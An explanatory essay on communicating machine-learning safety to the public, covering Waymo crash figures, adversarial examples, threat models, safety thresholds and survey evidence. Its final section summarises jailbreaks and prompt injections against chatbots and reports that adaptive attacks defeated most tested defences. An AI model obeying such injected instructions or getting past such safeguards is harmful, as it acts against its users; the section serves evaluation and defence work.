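# Assuring the public about machine-learning robustness and communicating levels of safety

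## What it means to assure the public that a machine-learning system is safe

Machine-learning systems drive taxis, read medical scans and steer robots. The organisations that build, test or regulate them use crash figures, certificates, grades, labels and warnings to tell the public how safe the systems are. In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the evidence and argument that justify it. Assuring the public means giving that confidence to people who did not build the system and mostly lack the expertise to do so.

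Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, makes a well-documented statement of this kind. It reports on its safety page that, up to June 2026, its cars had "95% fewer serious injury or worse crashes" than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

Someone deciding whether to put a child in a Waymo car needs to know more than that the cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The comparison includes everyone who drives in the same areas, even the drunk and the tired. A serious crash is one in which the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. The cars drove in cities without appreciable snow. Waymo did the counting itself, from reports that it must file with the federal regulator and that outsiders can download. Waymo says on the same page that the comparison does not aim to settle whether the cars are safe enough. It makes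 that judgement before it releases a version of the software, in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Much of this would apply to a claim about any new car. The rest of the difficulty comes from how people make machine-learning systems.

### How learned software differs from specified software

For conventional safety-critical software, engineers specify what the program must do, programmers turn that into instructions, and testers check the result against each requirement. With a learned model, developers instead collect examples, such as photographs labelled "pedestrian". An algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce a loss function, which scores the model's errors on those examples. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aerospace,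 rail and car engineers, explains that a learned component's behaviour is determined by data rather than by instructions. It adds that learning algorithms are stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in them, while classical software is essentially deterministic. No line of code specifies how the model recognises pedestrians, so an inspector cannot check that behaviour by comparing code with a requirement.

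This upsets the usual method of safety engineering, in which engineers try to identify every harm the system could cause, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and redesign until the risk is tolerable. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explains why nobody can identify every harm for a learned model. Good performance on the training examples does not guarantee good performance on new ones, and the statistical bounds that exist rest on assumptions that are violated in practice. What the training examples cover is also hard to determine. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers, and almost any two photographs differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel. Many projects reuse data gathered for another purpose, which makes the coverage even less clear.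 The model has trouble detecting when an input is unlike anything it trained on, and its parameters are too opaque for an inspector to find the gaps by reading them. Testers can therefore find failures but have no good way of knowing how many they have missed.

The same report notes that a 5 percent error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while critical software has to meet failure rates below one in a billion. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, draws the same contrast in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*. Taken literally, the ratio is fifty million to one. The comparison is loose because ImageNet errors are counted per picture, while safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation. A car that misreads one video frame can also fall back on the next frame, and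 often on radar or laser ranging. Even so, the committee is right that statistical learning alone will not close the gap, so designers have to build systems that can tolerate a good deal of misperception.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The National Academies report reproduces one in which AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, correctly labels a photograph of a school bus but labels it an ostrich when a particular faint pattern is added. The two pictures look identical to people, so the report magnifies the pattern tenfold to make it visible.

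The attack works because an image contains so many numbers. The simplest possible model would multiply each of the 120,000 values in a small photograph by a weight and add up the results to get a score for "school bus". The weights would all be the same size, but some would be positive and some negative. Someone who knows the weights can nudge every value very slightly in whichever direction lowers the score. If each nudge lowers it by one unit, the total drop is 120,000 units. Nudges of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total change of about 350 units (the square root of 120,000). Real networks are more complicated, but this helps explain why adversarial changes take little computation to find yet rarely turn up by chance, as Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

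In general, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are unusual, degraded or chosen to make it fail. Researchers who study classifiers often use a narrower definition. Brau and colleagues call a model *f* robust at an input *x*, for a distance ε, if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*′ within ε of *x*. This definition covers only stability, so a model that labels a truck as a bus, and keeps doing so however anyone alters the picture within ε, still counts as robust at that picture. For that reason, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. If a model classifies 95 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those 95, its accuracy is 95 percent and its robust accuracy under that attack is 55 percent.

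Such a number means little without its threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and can try. The ostrich attack assumes that the attacker has access to the digital image. The National Academies report describes a more realistic attack from 2018, in which researchers put specially designed stickers on stop signs and a model read the signs as speed limit signs. A model that withstands faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a few conspicuous stickers, so readers can't check a claim of robustness that omits the threat model.

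### Four properties that need separate evidence

Accuracy on ordinary inputs is the easiest property to measure and the one developers quote most often. That accuracy can disappear when conditions change, even if nobody is attacking the system. Models trained on images from one make of MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from another, according to the National Academies, and systems that diagnose pneumonia do badly on data from other hospitals. A racing drone that had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a small change to the racetrack, human champions beat it easily.

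Robustness to an attacker differs from robustness to accidents, because an attacker searches for the worst case, while accidents are closer to the typical one. A model can cope with rain, blur and a new camera, yet for every image of a school bus there may be a small change to the pixels that makes the model label it an ostrich. Nor does resistance to small pixel changes show that a model can cope with snow.

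Safety is a property of the whole system in use. The National Academies committee, adapting an international standard, defines risk in terms of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society will tolerate in that setting. A working model therefore doesn't guarantee a safe system, and a system can be safe even if its model makes mistakes, as when a car slows down and leaves more room whenever its perception is uncertain.

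The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped before any other vehicle did, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

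The NTSB account shows that the software perceived enough to stop and ask the right question, but the design left the decision to a person, who gave the wrong answer. The account does not establish that the car's vision was robust in the technical sense, but hardening the image model against faint pixel patterns would not have helped. The incident also does not affect the 95 percent figure, which counts crashes. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the federal road-safety regulator is now reviewing whether that update was adequate, and most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished applying it.

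A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a milder failure on a much larger scale. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in one day. But the cars occasionally asked a remote human to confirm their choice. Each request was cautious for a single car, but with so many lights out at once the requests piled up, and the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and suggests that such gridlock is hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

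### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

People can be confident in a system without evidence that it is safe. Definitions of trust differ between disciplines, but *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) finds that they converge on a willingness to accept vulnerability, supported by perceptions of competence, integrity and reliability. A passenger who reads while riding in a driverless taxi trusts it in this sense. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the taxi and its operator deserve to be relied on. A smooth ride or a familiar brand can easily change passengers' perceptions without changing the risk.

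Assurance ought to connect them. (The word has another use in AI safety. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to the narrower aim of making systems easy for human operators to analyse and understand.)

Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual reliability. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes the term from Lee and See, who studied how people use automation, and counts both overtrust and undertrust as failures, because overtrust exposes people to preventable harm and undertrust deprives them of the benefits of systems that work. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses that users have to recognise when a system is reliable and when it is not, and adapt. A passenger in a self-driving car who is moderately confident in both sunshine and a snowstorm has poorly calibrated trust, even if that confidence matches the car's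 average reliability.

Assurance also depends on what causes the public's trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers typically test for this by making a tool more or less reliable and measuring whether people's reliance changes. The same test works for public messages. If a seal raises confidence equally in a good product and a bad one, it has produced trust without assurance, even if the good product deserves that trust.

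*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that experience often makes people's reliance on a system less well calibrated, because satisfactory uses increase it faster than the evidence warrants and severe failures are too rare to bring it back down. Rough arithmetic supports this for cars. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, someone who takes a thousand five-mile rides has about one chance in a thousand of being in such a crash. In a car ten times as dangerous, the chance is about one in a hundred, so 99 out of 100 such riders would still complete their thousand rides without one.

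### Relying on people who can check

Most riders cannot judge the evidence themselves, either. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that planning a life takes more information than anyone can gather and verify alone. For riders, that information includes crash reports, sampling statistics and a model whose parameters experts cannot interpret. Waymo publishes its data for reanalysis, but an amateur who compared Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

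Lay people therefore depend on intermediaries such as regulators, accident investigators, auditors, academics and journalists, and have to decide whether to trust them. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a British research-assessment case study, sets out the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that placing trust intelligently requires some sense of others' competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. Judging these qualities is easier than auditing a neural network, but still difficult.

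Developers are poorly placed to assure the public that their own systems are safe. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) says developers should test their own models but "cannot earn trust through self-attestation", and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) favours outside assessors because they reduce conflicts of interest. However, *Closing the AI Trust Gap* acknowledges that the industry can capture a certifier that depends on it. An assessor's verdict is worth more when others can contest it, which is why *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, says organisations should decide both who performs an assessment and how people can challenge its justification.

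A good public safety statement is true, clear to its readers, and open to checking by people outside the organisation. It also raises or lowers readers' trust to bring it closer to what the evidence supports. A warning that leads people to use a system less is therefore a success if they had been relying on it too much. A campaign fails if it reassures people about a system without helping them judge it, even if the system is good. The National Academies committee, which declines to advocate broad public trust in these systems, likewise wants the public to know both the risks and the benefits.

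Outsiders can check Waymo's 95 percent figure by reproducing it from public records, but it is less clear that readers will understand it. They could easily think it covers snowstorms or stopped school buses, or that it means "safe enough". The page's introduction mentions, above the figure, that Waymo evaluates safety readiness through its safety case, but a reader who doesn't know the term may not realize that this is a separate judgment from the figure. A plainer explanation comes much further down, in an answer to a frequently asked question.

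## Deciding what to claim and how safe is safe enough

If a developer says only that "our model is robust", nobody outside the company can check the claim because it is too vague. A checkable claim states the system and version, the failure, the conditions or attacker, how often the failure happens, a rate to compare it with, and how certain the figures are.

Suppose the model reads road signs, and its developer has tested it with stickers like the ones researchers put on stop signs in 2018. The table fills in the claim one part at a time, with invented numbers.

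| Part of the claim | Answer for the road-sign model | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.2 | An update can undo earlier results |
| Failure | The model reads a stop sign as another sign | "Robust" might also refer to overlooked signs or false alarms |
| Conditions or attacker | Daylight; the attacker knows the model's parameters and may add two stickers | A model that withstands stickers may still fail in fog |
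| How often | 30 of 1,000 photographs of altered signs | "Rarely" could mean almost anything |
| Compared with what | Version 4.1 failed on 80 of the same 1,000 | Few readers know whether 3 percent is good |
| How certain | Probably between 2 and 4 percent | Another 1,000 photographs would give a slightly different count |

The developer can now say: "In daylight, an attacker who knows the parameters of version 4.2 and puts two stickers on a stop sign can make our model misread it about 3 percent of the time (probably between 2 and 4 percent). Version 4.1 failed 8 percent of the time in the same test." This is far less impressive than "our model is robust", but an outsider could show it to be wrong. The range is a 95 percent confidence interval, meaning that the method used to calculate it captures the true rate in 95 percent of cases. It accounts only for chance in the choice of photographs.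 If somebody finds a better way to place the stickers, the real failure rate could be much higher, however many photographs the developer tested.

Even a correct figure supports only a narrow claim. Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, separates claims about a model's performance from "social claims", such as that the model will save money or help patients. In one of Kou's hypothetical cases, a team reports that its misinformation detector is 95 percent accurate and reduces the workload of human moderators. Another team repeats the study and gets only 85 percent, but also finds that the workload falls. Confirming the 95 percent figure would not have been enough to establish the benefit to moderators. Likewise, even if others reproduced the road-sign figure exactly, the claim "our cars are safe at junctions" would still need evidence about the whole car.

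### Measurement, process and threshold

Developers can also base a claim on something other than a failure rate. Blumenthal's *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety* describes three approaches that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, identified for automated vehicles: measurement, process and threshold. According to RAND's *Safe Enough*, Uber's self-driving unit requested the work.

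Measurement lets a company report how many crashes its cars had per million miles. Blumenthal calls measurement the gold standard but says it is elusive, and Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) note that developers do not agree on how to measure safety meaningfully. Because crash data are scarce early on, developers also count events that may precede a crash, such as hard braking. These counts are hard to interpret because a car that seldom brakes hard may be anticipating danger well or failing to notice it.

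A company can use process evidence to claim that it followed recognised engineering standards or has a safety case. This is useful before the cars have driven far enough to measure their crash rate. Process evidence shows the public how carefully people worked, but not how often the cars will crash, and the documents are often proprietary.

A company needs a threshold before it can say "safe enough". The threshold might be human driving, the best performance the technology allows, or an absolute goal such as zero deaths. Blumenthal rates the comparison with human drivers as strong conceptually but weak functionally, and absolute goals as weak conceptually but strong functionally. This is probably because "better than a human driver" is easy to understand, but data on how humans drive on the particular roads in question are scarce. A fixed number is easier to test against, but someone has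 to justify the choice of number.

Explaining why a system is safe enough involves a value judgement. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, use the example of a lift. Whether its cables are a hundred times as strong as the load requires is a matter of fact, but whether they ought to be a thousand times as strong is a value judgement. Once someone has set the requirement, "safe enough" is a factual claim that the lift meets it, which could be false. A public statement that a system is "acceptably safe" should therefore include the threshold and who chose it.

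Blumenthal also considers how the source of evidence affects people's judgements of safety. RAND showed members of a survey panel combinations of evidence from eight sources and worked out statistically which sources influenced their judgements. It also asked them to rank the sources. Crash rates came first on both lists and the company's own position came last. But people seem to have limited insight into what persuades them, since state or local government ranked second by influence and sixth in their own rankings, and safety advocacy groups were the reverse.

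### True statements that mislead

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he divided this expectation into four maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. The maxim of quality is to say only what one believes and has evidence for. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and the maxim of manner is to be clear, brief and orderly. Kaas and Habli propose using these maxims to plan and judge safety communication. They consider relevance perhaps the most important, because what counts as a good answer depends on who is asking.

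Kaas and Habli's main example is a system that predicts when a patient in intensive care can come off a ventilator. A clinician asks which features the system uses, and the developer replies that it mainly uses the ones clinicians would expect, such as the level of sedation. Kaas and Habli consider this answer sufficient. The developer could add that these features matter on average across the training data, but not necessarily for any particular patient. Kaas and Habli think this would make the exchange less relevant.

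This seems wrong if the clinician is about to act on a prediction for one patient. The clinician may assume that the system weighed sedation heavily in this case, when it may have relied on something else. The developer's answer is true, but it misleads because of what it leaves out.

One problem is that Kaas and Habli assume the safety claim is true and take the purpose of the exchange to be persuading the listener of it. Members of the public can't assume the claim is true, and if the aim is to help them judge it, the maxim of quantity requires disclosing the known failures too. An imagined exchange with a regulator comes closer to this, as the developer admits that it never trained a version of the system without ethnicity, gender and age among its inputs, and warns that removing them might not reduce bias.

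Grice's account helps explain why omissions mislead. Listeners assume that the speaker has told them what matters, so they fill in the rest. For example, *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) gives figures that would allow an American bus company to say truthfully that its passengers are about 19 times less likely to die, per mile travelled, than people in cars. Many listeners would conclude that buses are safer overall. Yet for each mile driven, buses kill twice as many people outside the vehicle as cars do (1.6 against 0.8 per 100 million miles). Per hour, they kill slightly fewer outsiders than cars do, because buses are slow. A fair statement would have to specify whose safety it covers and the unit of travel.

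The best-known example in this field is the US road-safety regulator's estimate that driver error contributes to 94 percent of crashes. Advocates of self-driving cars have often promised, based on this figure, to prevent about that share of crashes. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) point out that some of those crashes would have happened without the error, and that new technology can cause new kinds of crash. Goodall adds that human drivers would still run into automated cars, so a 94 percent reduction would require banning human driving.

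### Choosing the reference point

The choice of comparison can make the same safety record look good or bad. The table uses a hypothetical car that has 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, counting even minor bumps. The human figures are Goodall's, while those for the previous version and the regulator's limit are invented.

| Reference point | Crashes per 100 million miles | What the company could say |
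|---|---|---|
| Zero failures | 0 | "Our car crashes ten times per million miles" |
| Average human driver | 2,020 | "Half as many crashes" |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver | 1,347 | "26 percent fewer crashes" |
| Driver with a child in the rear seat | 673 | "49 percent more crashes" |
| Previous version of the car | 800 | "25 percent more crashes" |
| Regulator's limit | 404 | "About two and a half times the limit" |

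Goodall derived the figure for careful drivers from a study that recorded more than 3,500 Americans over 30 million miles. This model driving made up an estimated 18.7 percent of the sampled driving but only 12.3 percent of the crashes. Driving in general was therefore about 1.5 times as risky as model driving (18.7 divided by 12.3), and dividing 2,020 by 1.5 gives about 1,347. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention. Excluding only drunk driving lowers the rate from 2,020 to 2,010, presumably because drunk driving is rare and most of these crashes were minor. Excluding it would surely have a larger effect on the rate of deaths.

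A comparison also has to use the same definition of a crash on both sides. Human drivers average 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles counting every bump, but only about 214 serious enough to report to the police. If a company counted only its own cars' police-reportable crashes and compared that rate with the 2,020, it could announce 89 percent fewer crashes for cars exactly as safe as the average driver.

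Each reference point has drawbacks. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) predicted that some people would accept only the elimination of risk, which no car can achieve. The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) instead describes simulated tests in which the company's software avoided collisions better than a model of a driver who is always attentive. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts this with a stricter standard, the "careful and competent" driver, who also adjusts to the situation. Comparing an update with the previous version is convenient, but a car can improve on a bad predecessor and still be dangerous. A regulator's limit is simple to apply, but the regulator needs good reasons for it.

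British law uses the careful and competent driver as its safety standard for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops with drivers and non-drivers in three parts of the country. Participants found the phrase ambiguous, but broadly accepted the standard once they understood that it was higher than average driving. They described it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom in terms of casualty figures. When they discussed particular crashes, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them, which brings the standard close to zero failures. The researchers describe the standard in one place as above the average driver and in another as "the standard of the very best drivers", so a company could meet the first description and fall far short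 of the second.

### How safe people say they want automated cars to be

Shariff and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average human a driver would have to be before they would accept a ride. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average. Respondents' high opinions of their own driving help explain this. The median respondent believed that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect. People who believe they drive much better than average have no reason to want a car that is only slightly better than average.

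The scale did not allow people to rate themselves below average, so Shariff and colleagues surveyed another 896 Americans using percentiles. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, had already argued that, for this reason, "safer than a human driver" might not satisfy most drivers. Goodall reports that 81 percent of the 504 people in Nees's online survey considered themselves safer than the median driver, and 66 percent wanted an automated car to be safer than they were.

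People may also hold machines to a higher standard than humans. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. In a third study by Shariff and colleagues, with 1,925 online participants, people on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent. The half who had first read about the better-than-average effect rated their own driving 12 points lower than the others did and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not differ detectably. Inflated self-ratings are associated with high demands, but correcting them may not lower the demands on self-driving cars.

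Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China how acceptable they found a range of accident risks, rather than asking directly for a threshold. Each person rated risks from either human-driven or self-driving cars, but not both. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, reused those answers and added answers from 549 people from South Korea. Half of the Koreans accepted a risk of 10 deaths per million people a year from human-driven cars, but only 2.2 from self-driving ones. On average across several levels of acceptance, the Koreans implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones, and the Chinese 4.7 times.

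To check their estimate, the same team described a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver to 120 young Koreans. Their willingness to ride did not differ significantly from that of an earlier group who had considered an ordinary taxi. This fits the estimate but doesn't show that five times is necessary, because nobody tested a taxi two or three times as safe.

British respondents seem easier to satisfy. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports surveys by DG Cities, a consultancy. In December 2024 it asked a representative sample of 1,000 people whether they would use an automated vehicle:

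| Safety compared with a careful and competent driver | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

DG Cities also built what it calls a staircase model to examine how safety statistics affect support. In a February 2025 survey, support for introducing the vehicles widely was almost twice as high if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10 percent as if they would make no difference. TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports that a 5 percent reduction raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters.

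The surveys do not show that the British want much less safety than Americans, or establish a single level of safety that "the public" demands, because their questions were too different. Shariff and colleagues asked Americans about riding in a self-driving car, and most refused a ride in one that was 10 percent safer. The British staircase questions were about allowing such cars on the roads. The Americans also chose a point on a slider that ran to 100 percent, which may have encouraged high answers.

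### From stated demands to real choices

These answers probably don't predict behaviour. South Korea's actual rate of road deaths was about eight times the rate that half of the Koreans called acceptable for human-driven cars, and the equivalent ratio in China was about 90. Most people in both countries presumably still travel by road. People who call a risk unacceptable in a survey may mean that they want it to be lower, even if they take it every day.

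People's behaviour is also an imperfect guide to the risks they accept. Commuters may take a risky road because they have no other way to get to work, and pedestrians never agreed to the risk from passing cars. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were judging hypothetical cars and that real behaviour could differ substantially.

Stated views can also change quickly. Cities Today reports on British road trials in which 68.3 percent of participants agreed beforehand that automated vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones, and 83.6 percent agreed afterwards. The demonstration route in London was only five miles long, so the ride itself told participants almost nothing about crash rates. (How trust in robotaxis has changed since then is a separate matter.)

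Some of the safety levels people ask for would be impossible to check. Goodall notes that most of Nees's participants wanted a car to be as safe as a driver between the 95th and 99th percentile. The large recording study contains 1,148 crashes among 3,546 drivers, so at least two-thirds of them had no crash. Drivers at the 70th and 99th percentiles therefore have the same crash record, and a car held to the 99th might never be allowed to crash.

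### Whether public demands should set the threshold

The main argument against letting them do so is that more people would die during the wait. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* used a model to compare road deaths if regulators allow automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with deaths if regulators wait until the cars are nearly perfect. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, early introduction could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 years, and more than half a million over 30 years in some cases. Requiring the cars to be four or five times as safe would mean losing many of these lives, and might deprive the cars of the driving experience they need to become that safe. It would also write people's mistaken beliefs about their own driving into the safety standard.

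But these savings depend on people using the cars. If only about one person in ten would ride in a car that is 10 percent safer, allowing the cars on the road will not by itself save many lives. Liu and colleagues also warn that early crashes could provoke a reaction that delays the technology further. Both points are predictions about behaviour based partly on the same kind of survey answers, so they deserve the same caution.

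A better argument for giving the public a say is that setting the safety threshold is a value judgement, and engineers have no special authority over those. The total number of deaths is not enough to decide it. Goodall describes a car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable although 900 fewer people die. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* likewise treats a net reduction in harm as the minimum, and adds that a software update could reverse that reduction. The people who would bear such risks can reasonably object to them, even if they cannot name a sensible crash rate.

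People can judge safety claims better if they know how dangerous roads already are. Suraci reports that 92 percent of British respondents guessed too low when asked how many people were killed or seriously injured in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure is 29,711. Suraci sees correcting this as a way to increase support for automated vehicles, but it may not work. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) analysed a representative American survey. People who worried more about local driving were slightly more inclined to rate AI as the better driver, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered that rating, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The study measured worry and did not test what happens when people learn the casualty figures. The figures are worth publishing even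 if support doesn't change, because nobody can interpret "10 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries" without a rough idea of how many there are.

On balance, surveys are a poor way to choose the safety threshold, though they are better at showing which harms people care about and which phrases they misunderstand. The public also does not seem to want to set the threshold. Participants in the Department for Transport's workshops thought the government should set it and wanted independent bodies to verify that companies meet it. In the DG Cities research that TransportXtra describes, over half of respondents wanted a regulator or government body to oversee safety, and only 30 percent trusted manufacturers to assess themselves.

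## Testing a system by attacking it

A claim such as "two stickers can make our model misread a stop sign about 3 percent of the time" needs a test in which somebody tries to make the model fail, because random testing seldom finds rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching even one failure. Someone who searches for the failure may find it quickly, and if a strong attacker can't find one, chance probably won't cause one either.

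### From a threat model to a number

The testers start by defining the threat model. For the road signs, they decide whether any misreading counts or only a specific kind, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. They also decide what the attacker knows about the model and how many stickers the attacker may use. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because developers cannot count on keeping a design secret. The testers then search for inputs that make the model fail and count how many they find.

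They can report the count as robust accuracy or as an attack success rate. In the earlier example, a model classified 95 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack fooled it on 40 of those. Its robust accuracy was 55 percent, because it still classified 55 of the 100 pictures correctly. The attack success rate was 42 percent (40 of 95), because for classifiers this rate usually excludes pictures the model got wrong before the attack.

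A bad model can look safe if it is judged only by its attack success rate. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, report attack success rates of 41 percent for one model and 15 percent for another. The second model, however, classified only 36 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84 percent for the first.

Carlini and colleagues give a formula for what the testers would ideally measure, the worst-case loss within a perturbation limit:

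E [ max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ], where the maximum covers every *x*′ with *D*(*x*, *x*′) < ε

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the model, *D* measures how far the altered picture *x*′ is from the original, and ε is the limit on that distance. If the loss *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the maximum is 1 whenever at least one permitted change makes the model answer incorrectly. E is the average over all pictures, so the formula gives the share of pictures on which an ideal attacker would succeed. Robust accuracy against that attacker is one minus this share.

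Nobody can try every permitted change to a picture. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers each. Tests usually let an attacker change each number by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Even if every number had to change by exactly 8, up or down, the number of possible pictures would have 925 digits. Attack programs instead follow the gradient, repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that increases the loss fastest. They can get stuck on a picture that the model still classifies correctly, even when another permitted picture would fool it.

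### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack test therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness. Each successful attack demonstrates a failure, but an unsuccessful one may have been too weak. A robust accuracy of 55 percent means "at most 55 percent", and a better attack on the same model and pictures can only lower it.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, shows how much further attacks can lower an estimate of robustness. It runs the same automated attacks on every model and also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each. One model's robust accuracy fell from 71.28 percent under the standard attacks to 64.20 percent under further attacks, and another's fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent.

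The best-known corrections came from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness. The usual attack programs then found few adversarial examples, but the examples still existed. When Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, accuracy fell to between 0 and 9 percent for six of the seven models, which is worse than guessing among ten categories. The seventh model's accuracy was 55 percent. The attacks stayed within the threat model that each defence's developers had chosen, so nobody could object that Athalye and colleagues had changed the test conditions.

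One of the other two defences held up well, with an accuracy of 47 percent. It used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered pictures.

*Obfuscated Gradients* also describes signs of a weak test. If the testers remove the limit on changes to the picture, the attack should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace the picture altogether. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. The success rate should also rise as the limit increases. Outsiders can use both checks without running an attack if the developer publishes results for several limits. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list other, more mundane faults, including unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets.

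*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes two cases similar to the 2018 episode. In 2017, researchers evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team later broke all thirteen defences it examined from 2018 to 2020.

### Recent tests of language models

Developers of chatbots and AI assistants worry about two main types of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker typically plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so that the model acts against the user's wishes.

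In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against such attacks. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. For one defence the rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Many developers had tested against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-perfect scores on such lists are often among the easiest to break.

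They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of test scenarios, an automated attack succeeded in 69 percent, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. With image classifiers, by contrast, programs found adversarial examples far more effectively than people could. A chatbot developer who reports only automated attacks may therefore have run too weak a test.

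Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their attack success rates therefore do not show how often an ordinary user would get through. They consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A developer might fairly claim that a filter stops casual misuse, but would need different evidence to claim that it stops a determined attacker.

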